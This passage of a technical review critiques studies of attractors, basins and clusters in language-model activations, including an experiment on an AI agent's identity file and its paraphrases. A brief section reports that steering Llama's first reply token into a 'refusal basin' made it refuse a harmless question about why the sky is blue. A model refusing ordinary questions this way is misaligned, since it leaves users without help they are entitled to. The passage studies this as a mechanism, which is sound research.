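These results all describe tokens in one text, and attention never connects the tokens of two separate prompts. The tokens of one prompt about Narnia could collapse to one point and those of another Narnia prompt to a different point, and the theorems would hold for both. The final position depends on where the tokens started, so the two points might be close if the prompts share words, but nothing in the theorems corresponds to a concept.

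Vasilenko's measurements also suggest that the tokens of the identity file had not collapsed at layer 8 of Llama. The distances among the versions were about 20 times larger when measured with the last token than with the average of the tokens. If the tokens had collapsed, these two vectors would be nearly the same and would give similar distances.

### Pushing a hidden state and watching what happens

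The most direct way to look for a pull is to move a hidden state and let the remaining layers run. In a 2025 abstract, Fernando and Guitchounts report moving Llama's last-token state to various points in a simplified space of its main directions of variation, then following it through the next 12 half-layers. States moved at layer 0 or layer 7 drifted back towards their original positions. States moved at later layers also drifted systematically, but not back to their original positions.

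This is the wrong depth for Chytas and Singh's clusters, which were clearest between layers 16 and 27. The result is also preliminary, according to the abstract, and the state could return in a few main directions while still differing in the thousands of others. Only the last token's state was moved, so attention can copy the missing information again from the undisturbed tokens before it. The state would then recover even if the layers didn't pull it towards a fixed region.

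Other experiments measure how much a change in an early layer affects the final hidden state. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts with last-token states $A$ and $B$ after the first layer. They replaced $A$ with a mixture, $A + \alpha(B - A)$, raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. If the layers responded in proportion, a plot of that distance against $\alpha$ would be a straight line. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the typical curve for trained OLMo and Qwen2 models was flat at first, jumped near the middle, and flattened again. In models with random weights, the curve was close to a straight line. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models.

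Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. Others call them activation plateaus, and *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes a long stretch of minimal change followed by a sudden "phase change". Stable regions are the best reason to think that hidden states lie in something like basins, because small displacements have much less effect than they would if the response were proportional, and models learn this behaviour.

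But the regions don't seem to correspond to concepts. There was a sharp boundary between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", though both describe the same house. Two prompts about picking up the phone to call "her" or "him" were also on opposite sides of a boundary. The prompts in each pair are separated because different words are likely to come next. When two prompts differed only in whether they said "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both were in one region. A single concept attractor would have to contain many of these regions.

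### What an exponent of 2.3 means

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether plateaus have a special shape in directions that correspond to concepts. They built 33 directions for 14 pairs of opposites (such as male and female), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Each direction was the average difference between the hidden states of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the last token's hidden state after layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards one of these directions, keeping its length the same, until the plateau broke, meaning that the state near the end of the network had changed by more than a set amount.

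Next, they rotated the state towards a mixture of two directions. Measure the push along each direction in units of the push that breaks the plateau on its own, and call the two amounts $x$ and $y$. The breaking points of the mixtures then lie close to the curve

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If $p$ is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same total distance as either direction alone. The layers then respond to the two directions as they would to any others. If $p$ is larger, the curve bulges outwards towards a square, so a mixture needs a longer push than a pure direction. For an equal mixture, $x$ and $y$ are both $2^{-1/p}$, and the total distance is $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The last column of the table gives the extra distance for each exponent, calculated from this formula.

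| Directions | Median exponent | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Components found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect later on | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Main directions of variation | 1.97 | −0.5% |

(A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break hidden states down into components that are often easy to interpret.)

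The concept directions stand out, but an exponent of 2.3 means that a mixture has to go less than 5 per cent further than a pure concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is larger, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a small artificial network where they knew the right directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the right ones. Their argument is plausible, although the artificial network is very different from a language model.

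They repeated the measurement in five more models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and the median exponent was above 2 in each. The repeats covered only concept directions, so the comparison with random directions comes from Gemma 2 9B alone.

The result bears only indirectly on concept attractors. It describes the shape of the boundary around a state and shows that moves along a concept direction cross it slightly sooner than mixed moves do. It doesn't measure whether a displaced state goes to the region for a concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could come from broad basins of attraction instead of the error correction they set out to find. They also note that some directions with high exponents don't behave like concepts at all.

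### Basins for languages

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test on concepts in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated a hidden state through a full circle, passed every point on the circle through a few layers, and measured how fast the output moved. Where the output moves slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring states together compared with the rest of the circle. They define a basin as a slow stretch with fast stretches on both sides.

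On circles through two states from real text, each state usually had its own basin, with a fast barrier between them. Artificial states with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier separated real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. At many layers, the artificial states also became shorter while real ones became longer, but the difference faded as the artificial states passed through more layers. This suggests that the layers pull unnatural states towards the area where natural text in general lies.

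Finlayson and colleagues averaged the hidden states of Wikipedia pages at layer 16 of Llama, separately for English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between these averages to choose the directions of rotation. Between layers 16 and 19, each language had its own basin, and the English basin was the largest. When they rotated English states towards Chinese, the model's next token changed from English to Chinese as the state moved from one basin to the other.

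They then used the basins to choose how strongly to steer. When they added the same Chinese vector to every English state at the best single strength, the next token was Chinese for 74.8 per cent of the tokens in a set of web text. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that its state landed in the middle of the Chinese basin, raised this to 77.9 per cent. On Wikipedia, the share rose from 68.1 to 69.1 per cent. These gains are small, but they mean the positions of the basins carry some information about what the model will do.

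This gives Chytas and Singh only limited support. The layers squeeze states in a basin more than those around it, but they could do this without bringing any two states closer in absolute terms. The experiment covers four layers and doesn't test whether a displaced state returns to a centroid. In some of the tests, including the one that linked basins to English or Chinese output, Finlayson and colleagues removed the text before the token, so they weren't studying how the model represents a whole prompt. A language is also a much broader category than Narnia, and it affects which words can come next, which seemed to determine the stable regions.

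Their refusal example shows why the type of step matters. They moved the state of only the first token in Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the states of the tokens that followed were also in that basin. Part of this persistence must come from the text, because the model reads its own refusal as it continues, so it isn't evidence that the layers alone hold a state in place.

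### A direct test of concept attractors

Recursive models, which apply the same network to their state over and over, allow a more direct test. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) describes displacing the state by one ten-thousandth of its length and tracking the difference over 16 further steps. In 100 states where the computation had finished, displacements in natural directions shrank to a median of 0.18 times their original size. Displacements in one other direction first grew 6.6-fold and were still about 1.9 times their original size at the end, although the uncertainty is large. When the computation was still under way, the same displacements grew until they were about as large as the state itself. So even with a repeated map, where the theory fits best, whether nearby states converge depends on the direction of the displacement and on whether the computation has finished.

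A similar experiment on Llama could use Chytas and Singh's prompts about four fictional worlds. A researcher would use half of the prompts to compute each world's centroid at layer 24, then displace the activations of the other half at an earlier layer, such as 12. The displacement should affect every token, so that attention can't restore the state from undisturbed text. Its size should range from a fraction of the usual distance between two prompts about the same world to several times that distance. Its direction should vary too, including random directions, differences between ordinary texts, and the direction from one world to another.

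The researcher then checks where the displaced states are at layer 24. If a Narnia prompt returns to its own position, it has a basin, but perhaps not one shared with other Narnia prompts. If there is a concept attractor, the prompt should end up within the usual spread of Narnia prompts, even if it doesn't return to its own position, and large enough displacements towards *Star Wars* should take it to the *Star Wars* region instead. The researcher should repeat this with groups of unrelated prompts. If these return to their group's centroid just as reliably, the shared concept doesn't explain the return.

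The mixing method of Janiak and colleagues would give a second test with the same prompts, which form 84 pairs about the same world and 294 pairs about different worlds. If worlds have basins, mixing two Narnia prompts should give a gradual change at layer 24, while mixing a Narnia prompt with a *Star Wars* prompt should give a sharp jump. The same-world and different-world pairs would need to match in their final word and in how similar their predicted next tokens are, because otherwise a jump could come from a difference in the predicted next word. If the jumps are equally sharp in both kinds of pair, the boundaries lie between individual prompts, and "attractor" is the wrong word for the cluster of Narnia prompts.

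## Is a tight cluster the fingerprint of one document?

Chytas and Singh's attractors mostly correspond to subjects, such as Narnia or a programming language. In April 2026, Vasilenko made the narrower proposal that the file defining one AI agent acts as a set of coordinates in a model's activation space, and that any rewording of the file leads to the same place. The experiment was small (the computing cost about three dollars), but it had more controls than most work on clusters. The most important control was a second agent called Sigma. Paraphrases of Sigma's file also formed a tight cluster, and Vasilenko concluded that paraphrases of any coherent document would probably do the same.

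### One agent, seven paraphrases and seven other agents

The first agent, YAR, is meant to keep the same identity across sessions. Its file, which Vasilenko calls the cognitive core, is the mostly Russian text described earlier. Seven paraphrases keep the content but change the wording, sentence structure and section order. A person wrote them, because a language model might have given them all the same style. Seven more files define other agents. The files range from 1,386 to 1,875 tokens, and the original has 1,631.

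Vasilenko ran the 15 files through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, averaged each file's hidden states after layers 8, 16 and 24, and computed the cosine distances between the averages. Vasilenko chose the layers before collecting the data, which avoids the bias of picking the layer with the clearest clusters. The table gives the average distances. Its last two columns come from controls described in the following sections.

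| Model and layer | Among YAR's eight versions | YAR's versions to the seven other agents | YAR's versions to agents in YAR's template | Among Sigma's versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.0223 | 0.0120 |
| Llama, 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.0258 | 0.0144 |
| Llama, 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.0182 | 0.0084 |
| Gemma, 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 0.0088 | 0.0042 |
| Gemma, 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 0.0074 | 0.0040 |
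| Gemma, 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.0074 | 0.0041 |

At layer 24 of Llama, versions of YAR's file were on average 0.0070 apart from one another and 0.0221 apart from other agents' files, about three times as far. The ratio is between 2.5 and 3.2 in every row. YAR's versions therefore do form a cluster, in the sense that they are closer to one another than to the seven other files.

### Eighty-four distances from fifteen files

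The published statistics make the evidence for this look much stronger than it is. Vasilenko's t-test gives p-values from 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸ to 2.8 × 10⁻³⁶ in Llama, but it treats 84 distances as independent, 28 among YAR's versions and 56 between those versions and the other files.

But one unusual paraphrase would change 14 of the 84 distances, seven to the other versions of YAR and seven to the other agents. An unusual control file would change eight. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016), a paper on statistics for brain imaging, makes the general point that an estimate of the distance between $i$ and $j$ isn't independent of the estimate for $i$ and $k$.

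Biologists call this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the difference between the rats' average and a hypothetical value. Averaging each rat's measurements first, so that the sample is two rats, gives 0.287.

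The remedy for YAR is to shuffle whole files between the groups instead of shuffling distances. Researchers who compare tables of distances between species do the same. The smallest p-value this can give, as calculated earlier, is about 0.00016. That is still good evidence that the two groups differ, but the p-value is 23 orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻²⁷.

Shuffling files also doesn't solve the more basic problem that, for a claim about identity files in general, the main experiment has a sample of one. Lazic points out that measuring the same rat more often makes the estimate for that rat more precise but adds no information about other rats. Likewise, more paraphrases of YAR's file would locate YAR more precisely without showing how other identity files behave.

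### The effect size has a ceiling

The headline effect size, a d of about 1.9, has the opposite problem because it understates the separation. As explained earlier, it divides by the spread of all 84 distances pooled, so it can't go far above 2 no matter how clean the separation is.

The ceiling comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share $q$ of all the distances are within the group, that the rest are between groups, and that the two averages differ by $\Delta$. Even if every within-group distance were identical, and every between-group distance too, the spread of all the distances lumped together would be $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Dividing the gap by this spread gives

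$$d_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $q$ is 28/84, or one third, which gives 2.12. Applying the lumped formula to the published averages and spreads for Llama's three layers reproduces the reported values of 1.912, 1.886 and 1.907 to two decimal places.

The lumped d hardly changes with the cluster's strength. If the gap at layer 24 doubled while the spreads stayed the same, the lumped d would rise only from 1.91 to 2.06, while a d based on the spread inside the groups would rise from 4.4 to 8.8. So an effect that looks equally strong at every layer, in both models and under several controls may only show that the lumped d is close to its ceiling in every case. The distances themselves are a better guide to the cluster's strength.

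### A shared template accounts for part of the gap

Agents' files contain headings and blocks of JSON, a format for structured data, so layout could account for some of the distance between YAR and the others. To test this, Vasilenko gave the seven control agents YAR's JSON structure, which changed the average distance in Llama by only 0.0009. A stricter control used files with exactly YAR's headings, sections and JSON fields, and changed only the description of the agent.

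The stricter control made more difference. At layer 24 of Llama, the average distance from YAR's versions fell from 0.0221 to 0.0182. Vasilenko attributes about 15 per cent of the primary effect to structure, but that figure seems to come from dividing the change by the whole distance between YAR and the other agents. The effect is the gap between that distance and the distance among YAR's versions. The template accounts for 24, 34 and 26 per cent of that gap at Llama's three layers, and 26, 16 and 2 per cent at Gemma's.

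Layout doesn't explain most of the cluster, because YAR's versions were still more than twice as far from these files as from one another in every row. However, this control seems to have had only three files. The eight versions and three controls make eleven files, which can be split into groups of eight and three in only 165 ways. No test that shuffles whole files could therefore give a p-value below 0.006, yet Vasilenko reports values below 0.0001. With so few files, we also can't conclude that Gemma's deeper layers are completely insensitive to structure, because the p-value of 0.086 at layer 16 is compatible with both no effect and the 16 per cent above.

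What is left may reflect shared vocabulary rather than the agent's identity in any deep sense. A paraphrase probably keeps the agent's name, command names and technical terms, and the average of a text's hidden states reflects which words the text contains. As a control, replacing those words consistently across the file would separate the effect of vocabulary from that of content.

### The cluster appears only in the average

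In the earlier comparison at layer 8, the cluster almost disappeared with last-token reading. One possible reason is that the final token of a long file retains little information about the beginning. To check this, Vasilenko cut the files to 512 and 256 tokens and read the last token again. The effect size was still about zero, while averaging over 256 tokens gave a d above 2.3. File length therefore doesn't explain why the cluster is missing at the last token.

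Vasilenko concludes that identity is a property of the whole sequence, spread over its tokens. That may be right, but it makes it harder to claim that the file puts the model in a particular region, because Llama never computes the average of a file's hidden states; the researcher does that afterwards. When the model starts to reply, it works from the state at the last position and whatever attention brings there from earlier tokens. At the end of the file, the last-position state was about as close to the corresponding state for another agent as to the one for a paraphrase.

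The model can still use the file, since attention can retrieve the relevant details when a question needs them, and a prompt affects what a model writes. But the evidence is about a summary of the text's representation, not a state the model is in while it acts as YAR.

### Sigma's paraphrases cluster too

The controls so far compare YAR's paraphrases with different documents, so they can't show whether YAR's file has a special region or paraphrases of any document are close together. Vasilenko therefore made seven paraphrases of the file for one of the control agents, a financial analyst called Sigma.

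At layer 24 of Llama, Sigma's versions were 0.0084 apart on average, while the cross-agent distance was 0.0285, or 3.4 times as large. That ratio is at least as large as YAR's in the main experiment. The pattern was the same at the other layers and in Gemma. Vasilenko therefore accepts that the clustering of paraphrases is a general property of language models and not specific to identity files.

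So YAR's cluster fails one half of the definition of distinctiveness, because a comparable text produces the same pattern. The evidence for the other half is stronger, since none of the seven original controls fell inside the cluster at layers 8 and 24 of Llama. But ranking YAR against many documents would be a much more demanding test than comparing it with seven.

The published numbers also allow a rough check of whether YAR's region is unusually far from its neighbours. For vectors of about equal length, the average distance between the members of two groups is roughly the distance between the groups' centroids plus the scatter inside each group:

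$$D_{\text{between}} \approx D_{\text{centroids}} + \tfrac{7}{16} D_{\text{YAR}} + \tfrac{6}{14} D_{\text{controls}}$$

The fractions come from the group sizes, eight and seven. Vasilenko gives the distance between the two centroids at layer 24 of Llama as 0.0105. Solving for the remaining term gives an average distance of about 0.020 between the seven control agents, compared with 0.022 between YAR's versions and the controls. In Llama, YAR is therefore about as far from the other agents as they are from each other. In Gemma, the same calculation gives 0.0045 for the controls and 0.0075 for YAR, so YAR is somewhat farther from the other agents than they are from each other.

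Even a region that no other agent occupies might not be a natural unit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual when a language model plays a character, treats it as a hypothesis that coherent personas occupy stable regions. It argues that if the space is a smooth continuum, drawing a region around one persona is arbitrary. The YAR experiment has no files halfway between YAR and another agent, so it can't show whether there is a boundary between them.

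### Why YAR's cluster might be tighter than Sigma's

Vasilenko still sees something specific in YAR, because its versions were closer together than Sigma's in all six rows of the table, with effect sizes between 0.46 and 0.88. Vasilenko attributes the difference to YAR's longer, more elaborate file, which would give it a richer fingerprint.

The difference is small compared with the clustering. At layer 24 of Llama, YAR's versions are 0.0014 closer together than Sigma's, while the gap between YAR's versions and the other agents is 0.0151. Sigma's paraphrases would therefore have produced all but about nine per cent of the gap. The remainder is similar at Llama's other two layers and ranges from 10 to 29 per cent in Gemma.

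The p-values in Llama, 0.091, 0.053 and 0.044, are consistent with a test that treats the 28 distances per agent as independent. None of them would pass the threshold of 0.0167 that Vasilenko uses elsewhere to allow for testing three layers. Gemma's are lower, at 0.014, 0.024 and 0.001, but they have the same problem with independence. The six rows agree, but they aren't six independent confirmations because they all use the same two sets of paraphrases.

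More importantly, this comparison has only one elaborate document and one simple one, and they differ in many other ways, most obviously in length. Vasilenko reports 609 words for YAR's file and 146 for Sigma's. As explained earlier, averaging over more tokens makes texts look closer together. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, tested this by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. In DeBERTa, a model that turns texts into vectors, the average distance between comments fell from 0.096 at 10 words to 0.032 at 150. In mpnet, a similar model trained to compare sentences, the distance barely changed. Llama never had that training, but it is a different model from DeBERTa, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in Llama.

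Length alone could explain why Sigma's distances are 1.1 to 1.5 times as large as YAR's. Sigma is about a quarter as long, so its distances would be about four times as large if the differences between paraphrases were independent from token to token. But even a slight correlation between the tokens of a paraphrase greatly weakens the effect of length. With 1,631 tokens for YAR and about 390 for Sigma, the earlier formula for correlated tokens reproduces the observed ratios exactly if the correlation is between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent, which is plausible.

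Sigma's 146-word count is hard to reconcile with Vasilenko's report that all seven control agents, including Sigma, have files of at least 1,386 tokens. Sigma's file would need more than nine tokens per word to reach that length, while YAR's has 2.7. Perhaps the Sigma comparison used a shorter file, or the word count left out structured parts of the text. If the two files have similar numbers of tokens, length can't explain why YAR's cluster is tighter.

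The other obvious difference is the paraphrasing. The distances within a group depend on how far the paraphrases depart from the original as well as on the document. If someone rewrites one file cautiously and another freely, the first will form a tighter cluster than the second, even if the two files are equally distinctive.

YAR's original file may not be at the centre of its own cluster. In a later experiment, it was 0.006 from the centroid of the eight versions at layer 24 of Llama. The versions are 0.0070 apart on average, so a typical version should be about 0.003 from the centroid. The later experiment may have given the model the file in a slightly different way, which could account for the extra distance. If not, the seven paraphrases share something that the original lacks, perhaps the habits of the person who wrote them.

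### Parts of YAR's file are farther away than other agents

Vasilenko also tested whether a short text could reach the region, mainly by comparing a summary of YAR's file with 30 random excerpts of the same length. In Llama, the excerpts were between 0.36 and 0.58 from the centroid of YAR's versions. The summary was closer to the centroid than every excerpt in both models. In the comparison that Vasilenko highlights, the summary's distance was 0.248 and the nearest excerpt's was 0.522.

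Vasilenko concludes that a document has to be structurally complete to reach the attractor, but the other agents' complete files give a more revealing comparison. In Llama, their distance from YAR's centroid is between 0.019 and 0.028, calculated as the average distance to YAR's versions minus the scatter among those versions. Text taken directly from YAR's file was therefore more than ten times as far from YAR's centroid as a complete file about another agent.

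Length and form clearly outweigh content here. A text that describes YAR accurately can be far outside the cluster, while one unrelated to YAR can be just outside its edge. If the region were a fingerprint of YAR's content, we would expect an excerpt from YAR's file to be closer to it than a description of a financial analyst.

One likely cause of the distance is the first token, whose hidden state can have a very large norm and be nearly the same for every text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that this happens within two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, even without the special token that normally marks the beginning. The model distinguishes the first position by the fact that it can attend only to itself.

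If Vasilenko's averages include that token, it would increase the distance between short excerpts and complete files. With the invented lengths from the earlier example, a 100-token excerpt and a 1,631-token file would be 0.52 apart even if all their other tokens had the same average. Between complete files of 1,386 and 1,875 tokens, the two ends of the permitted range, the token would add only about 0.0015.

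*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared related words using averaged hidden states. When the average included the first token, almost any pair of words, even a random one, had a cosine similarity near 1.000, so the study left that token out.

The first token can't explain why the summary was closer than the excerpts, since they had the same length. Content probably matters here, because a summary covers the whole file and an excerpt covers only part of it. Mixing topics may also have a more general effect, whatever the file. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) built longer texts by joining sentences and measured how close together the resulting vectors were. The vectors drew together quickly when the sentences came from different places, but slowly when one sentence was repeated. A summary that touches on all of YAR's topics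 could therefore be nearer the middle of the space than an excerpt about one of them. A summary of another agent's file would have shown how much of the advantage is specific to YAR.

### Reading a paper about YAR

Another test examined whether a description of the agent YAR moves the model's representation towards YAR's region. The model read a draft of Vasilenko's own paper about YAR, without the identity file. For comparison, it also read an unrelated paper on protein folding and a short neutral prompt. The table gives their distances from YAR's centroid at layer 24.

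| Text | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.762 | 0.188 |
| Paper on protein folding | 0.347 | 0.081 |
| Paper about YAR | 0.268 | 0.050 |
| YAR's file followed by the paper about YAR | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| YAR's file | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Vasilenko calculates that the paper about YAR covers 65 per cent of the distance from the neutral prompt to YAR's file in Llama, and 74 per cent in Gemma. By the same calculation, the protein-folding paper covers 55 and 58 per cent. So most of the movement towards YAR's file came from reading a scientific paper, on any subject, instead of a short prompt.

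The remaining 10 to 16 points could reflect knowledge about YAR or just the paper's general subject. A paper about an AI agent shares words such as "memory" and "agent" with every file in the experiment, while a paper on protein folding doesn't. The centroids of YAR and the control agents are very close together compared with these distances, so the paper about YAR is probably almost as close to the other agents as it is to YAR. A paper about a different AI agent would have been a better comparison than one on protein folding.

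The protein-folding paper's greater length, 4,096 tokens against 1,361, may make the test conservative, because averaging over more tokens is more likely to bring the paper closer to every long text than to push it away from YAR. Vasilenko also considers the test conservative, but argues that this is because more tokens dilute the signal. If length did push the unrelated paper away from YAR, the test would be easier to pass.

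Adding the paper after YAR's file increased the distance from 0.006 to 0.083 in Llama, which Vasilenko describes as a distraction that dilutes the identity signal. Averaging alone would produce much of this increase. The combined text has 1,631 tokens from one document and 1,361 from the other, so its average is a mixture of the two documents' averages in those proportions. Mixing two vectors with a cosine of 0.732 in this way gives a vector at a distance of about 0.06 from the first. Any second document would cause a similar shift, whatever its effect on the model's behaviour.

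### Two extra answers in the steering trial

None of these measurements shows that the region affects what the model writes. In a small attempt to test this, Vasilenko subtracted the control agents' centroid from YAR's centroid at layer 24 of Llama, scaled the difference to length 1, and added it to the hidden states during generation. Subtracting the controls was a good choice because it removes most of what all agents' files have in common.

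The model answered five questions in Russian, such as "What is important in your work?". A keyword search gave each answer up to one point on each of five criteria, including continuity of memory, producing JSON commands and taking the initiative. Without steering, the average score was 1.40 out of 5. It rose to 1.80 at a steering strength of 5, then fell to 1.40, 0.80 and 0.40 at strengths of 10, 15 and 20. With YAR's complete file in the prompt, the average was 2.00.

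The average score over five answers rose from 1.40 to 1.80, which is a rise in total from seven points to nine. The entire gain came from the memory criterion, which five answers met instead of three. The scores for JSON commands and initiative stayed at zero. One of the five questions asked directly what the model remembered from past conversations, so a slight push towards words about memory could have been enough to produce the gain. The result also comes from the best of four strengths, and Vasilenko calls it exploratory. The trial in Gemma failed because the model has no separate place for system instructions, and Gemma's score was lower with YAR's file than without it.

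A change of this size could also come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a random direction as a control when steering the language model OLMo. At one strength, the random direction lowered the rate of the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points, although the intended directions had much larger effects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with users' mistakes with 320 random directions, all adjusted to disturb neutral text by the same amount. The vector moved the model's score by 4.23, and the strongest five per cent of the random directions moved it by at least 2.35.

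Luo and colleagues also found that beating random directions isn't enough to show that an effect is specific. When they rebuilt the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative members of its example pairs, 4 of 320 rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with cosines above 0.8. The equivalent test for YAR would be to build a vector in the same way for each of the seven control agents and score it on the same five questions. If Sigma's vector also produced two more answers about memory, the gain would not be specific to YAR.

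## Could the same clusters arise by chance or in an untrained network?

Vasilenko's Sigma control compared one document with another. Most studies of clusters use an easier comparison, a null model, which repeats the measurement after removing one thing the claimed explanation depends on. If the cluster doesn't change, the explanation is doubtful. Four null models matter most here.

| Null model | What it removes | What a cluster that beats it can't be explained by |
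|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between each text and its concept | An arbitrary grouping of the same texts |
| Random groups of equal size | The rule that formed the groups | Group size, or picking the best of several groups |
| Untrained network | Everything the model learned | The words in the texts plus the model's architecture |
| Scrambled word order | Sentences and their meaning | Vocabulary alone |

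### Shuffled labels and random groups

Pandey and colleagues' categories passed a permutation test, which shuffles the labels. The test assumes that, if the labels meant nothing, any text could equally well have had any label. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that samples that come in groups need restricted shuffles. For example, in a study of 20 files with five paraphrases each, the researcher should give all five paraphrases of a file the same label in each shuffle. Otherwise the shuffle splits up sets of near-copies, and the shuffled groups look much looser than any real grouping of files would.

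Random groups are a useful baseline when a score depends on the number of groups. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) divided 2,000 inputs into four groups, looked within each group for attention heads that tend to be active together, and kept the best of the four scores, which was 0.191. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 when two groupings agree only by chance. When the same inputs were divided into four groups at random, ten times, the best scores averaged 0.085 and reached 0.151, because the best of four noisy scores is usually above zero.

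The real score beat all ten, and the paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00. Ten random divisions can't support a figure that low. The standard estimate counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of null scores}}$$

With only ten random divisions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. The real score was about three standard deviations above the random average, so more random divisions would probably have given a lower p-value.

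The same bias is larger when there are more candidates to pick from. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for single coordinates of the hidden state whose sign, positive or negative, picks out the words for a concept. A useless coordinate scores 0.5, but they kept the best of thousands for each concept. To measure what chance would give, they replaced each concept's 50 tokens with 50 random ones, 100 times. The top five per cent of random sets scored above a threshold of 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. The real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88, well above this threshold, but a score of 0.62 would have been consistent with chance.

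Random groups are too weak a comparison when an algorithm found the clusters using the distances between texts. Suppose that texts are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and an algorithm cuts the line in the middle. The average distance is 0.17 within a half and 0.5 between halves, a ratio of 3. Random halves have a ratio of about 1, so the algorithm's clusters would look tighter than random groups even though the data has no real groups. A fairer test is to run the same algorithm on data without groups, such as the same activations with each coordinate shuffled separately across texts. Chytas and Singh, and Vasilenko, sorted their texts by concept or agent, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

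### An untrained network can cluster texts by their words

Some clusters could exist before a model is trained. Suppose an untrained model gives every word an independent random vector of the same length. In thousands of dimensions, these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the similarity between two texts' average vectors depends mostly on how many words they share. If two related texts each contain 100 different words and share 60 of them, the cosine of their averages is about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for two unrelated texts of the same length that share 10. The related texts are much closer even though the vectors contain no information about what the words mean. Layers with random weights will blur this pattern, but they needn't erase it.

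*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues generally for testing against networks like this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

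The paper's own example is a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the hidden states of each sentence, and looked at the main directions of variation in every layer. Several directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only about 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold, and about one unrelated direction in 20 will pass by chance. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for testing many directions, and they expect that doing so would remove these results. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

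Correcting for the number of tests doesn't rule out every misleading result. In a second experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. Probes on the trained model were not significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer, though their advantage grew in the later layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but beating random guessing is poor evidence that it did, since much of a review's sentiment is probably in its words.

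They repeated the comparison for two other properties. When probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. For the latitude and longitude of places, they used the small model Pythia 160M and randomised its layers but kept its trained word vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. The random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model was clearly better by the last layers, but most of the location information was already in the word vectors.

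Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the layers add anything to them. The paper also suggests a random rotation of all the hidden states, but this can't test the clusters because it preserves the angles between vectors, and therefore their cosine distances.

### The right number for the wrong claim

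The paper sorts errors in interpretability research into four kinds: ordinary estimation errors, such as forgetting to correct for many tests; explanations that fit badly; incompatible explanations that fit equally well; and claims about a quantity other than the one measured. The last kind is the most relevant to clusters. In the paper's example, a researcher finds that a probe can read a concept from a network and reports that the network computes the concept. A researcher who measures how tight a cluster is and claims that it is distinctive makes the same mistake.

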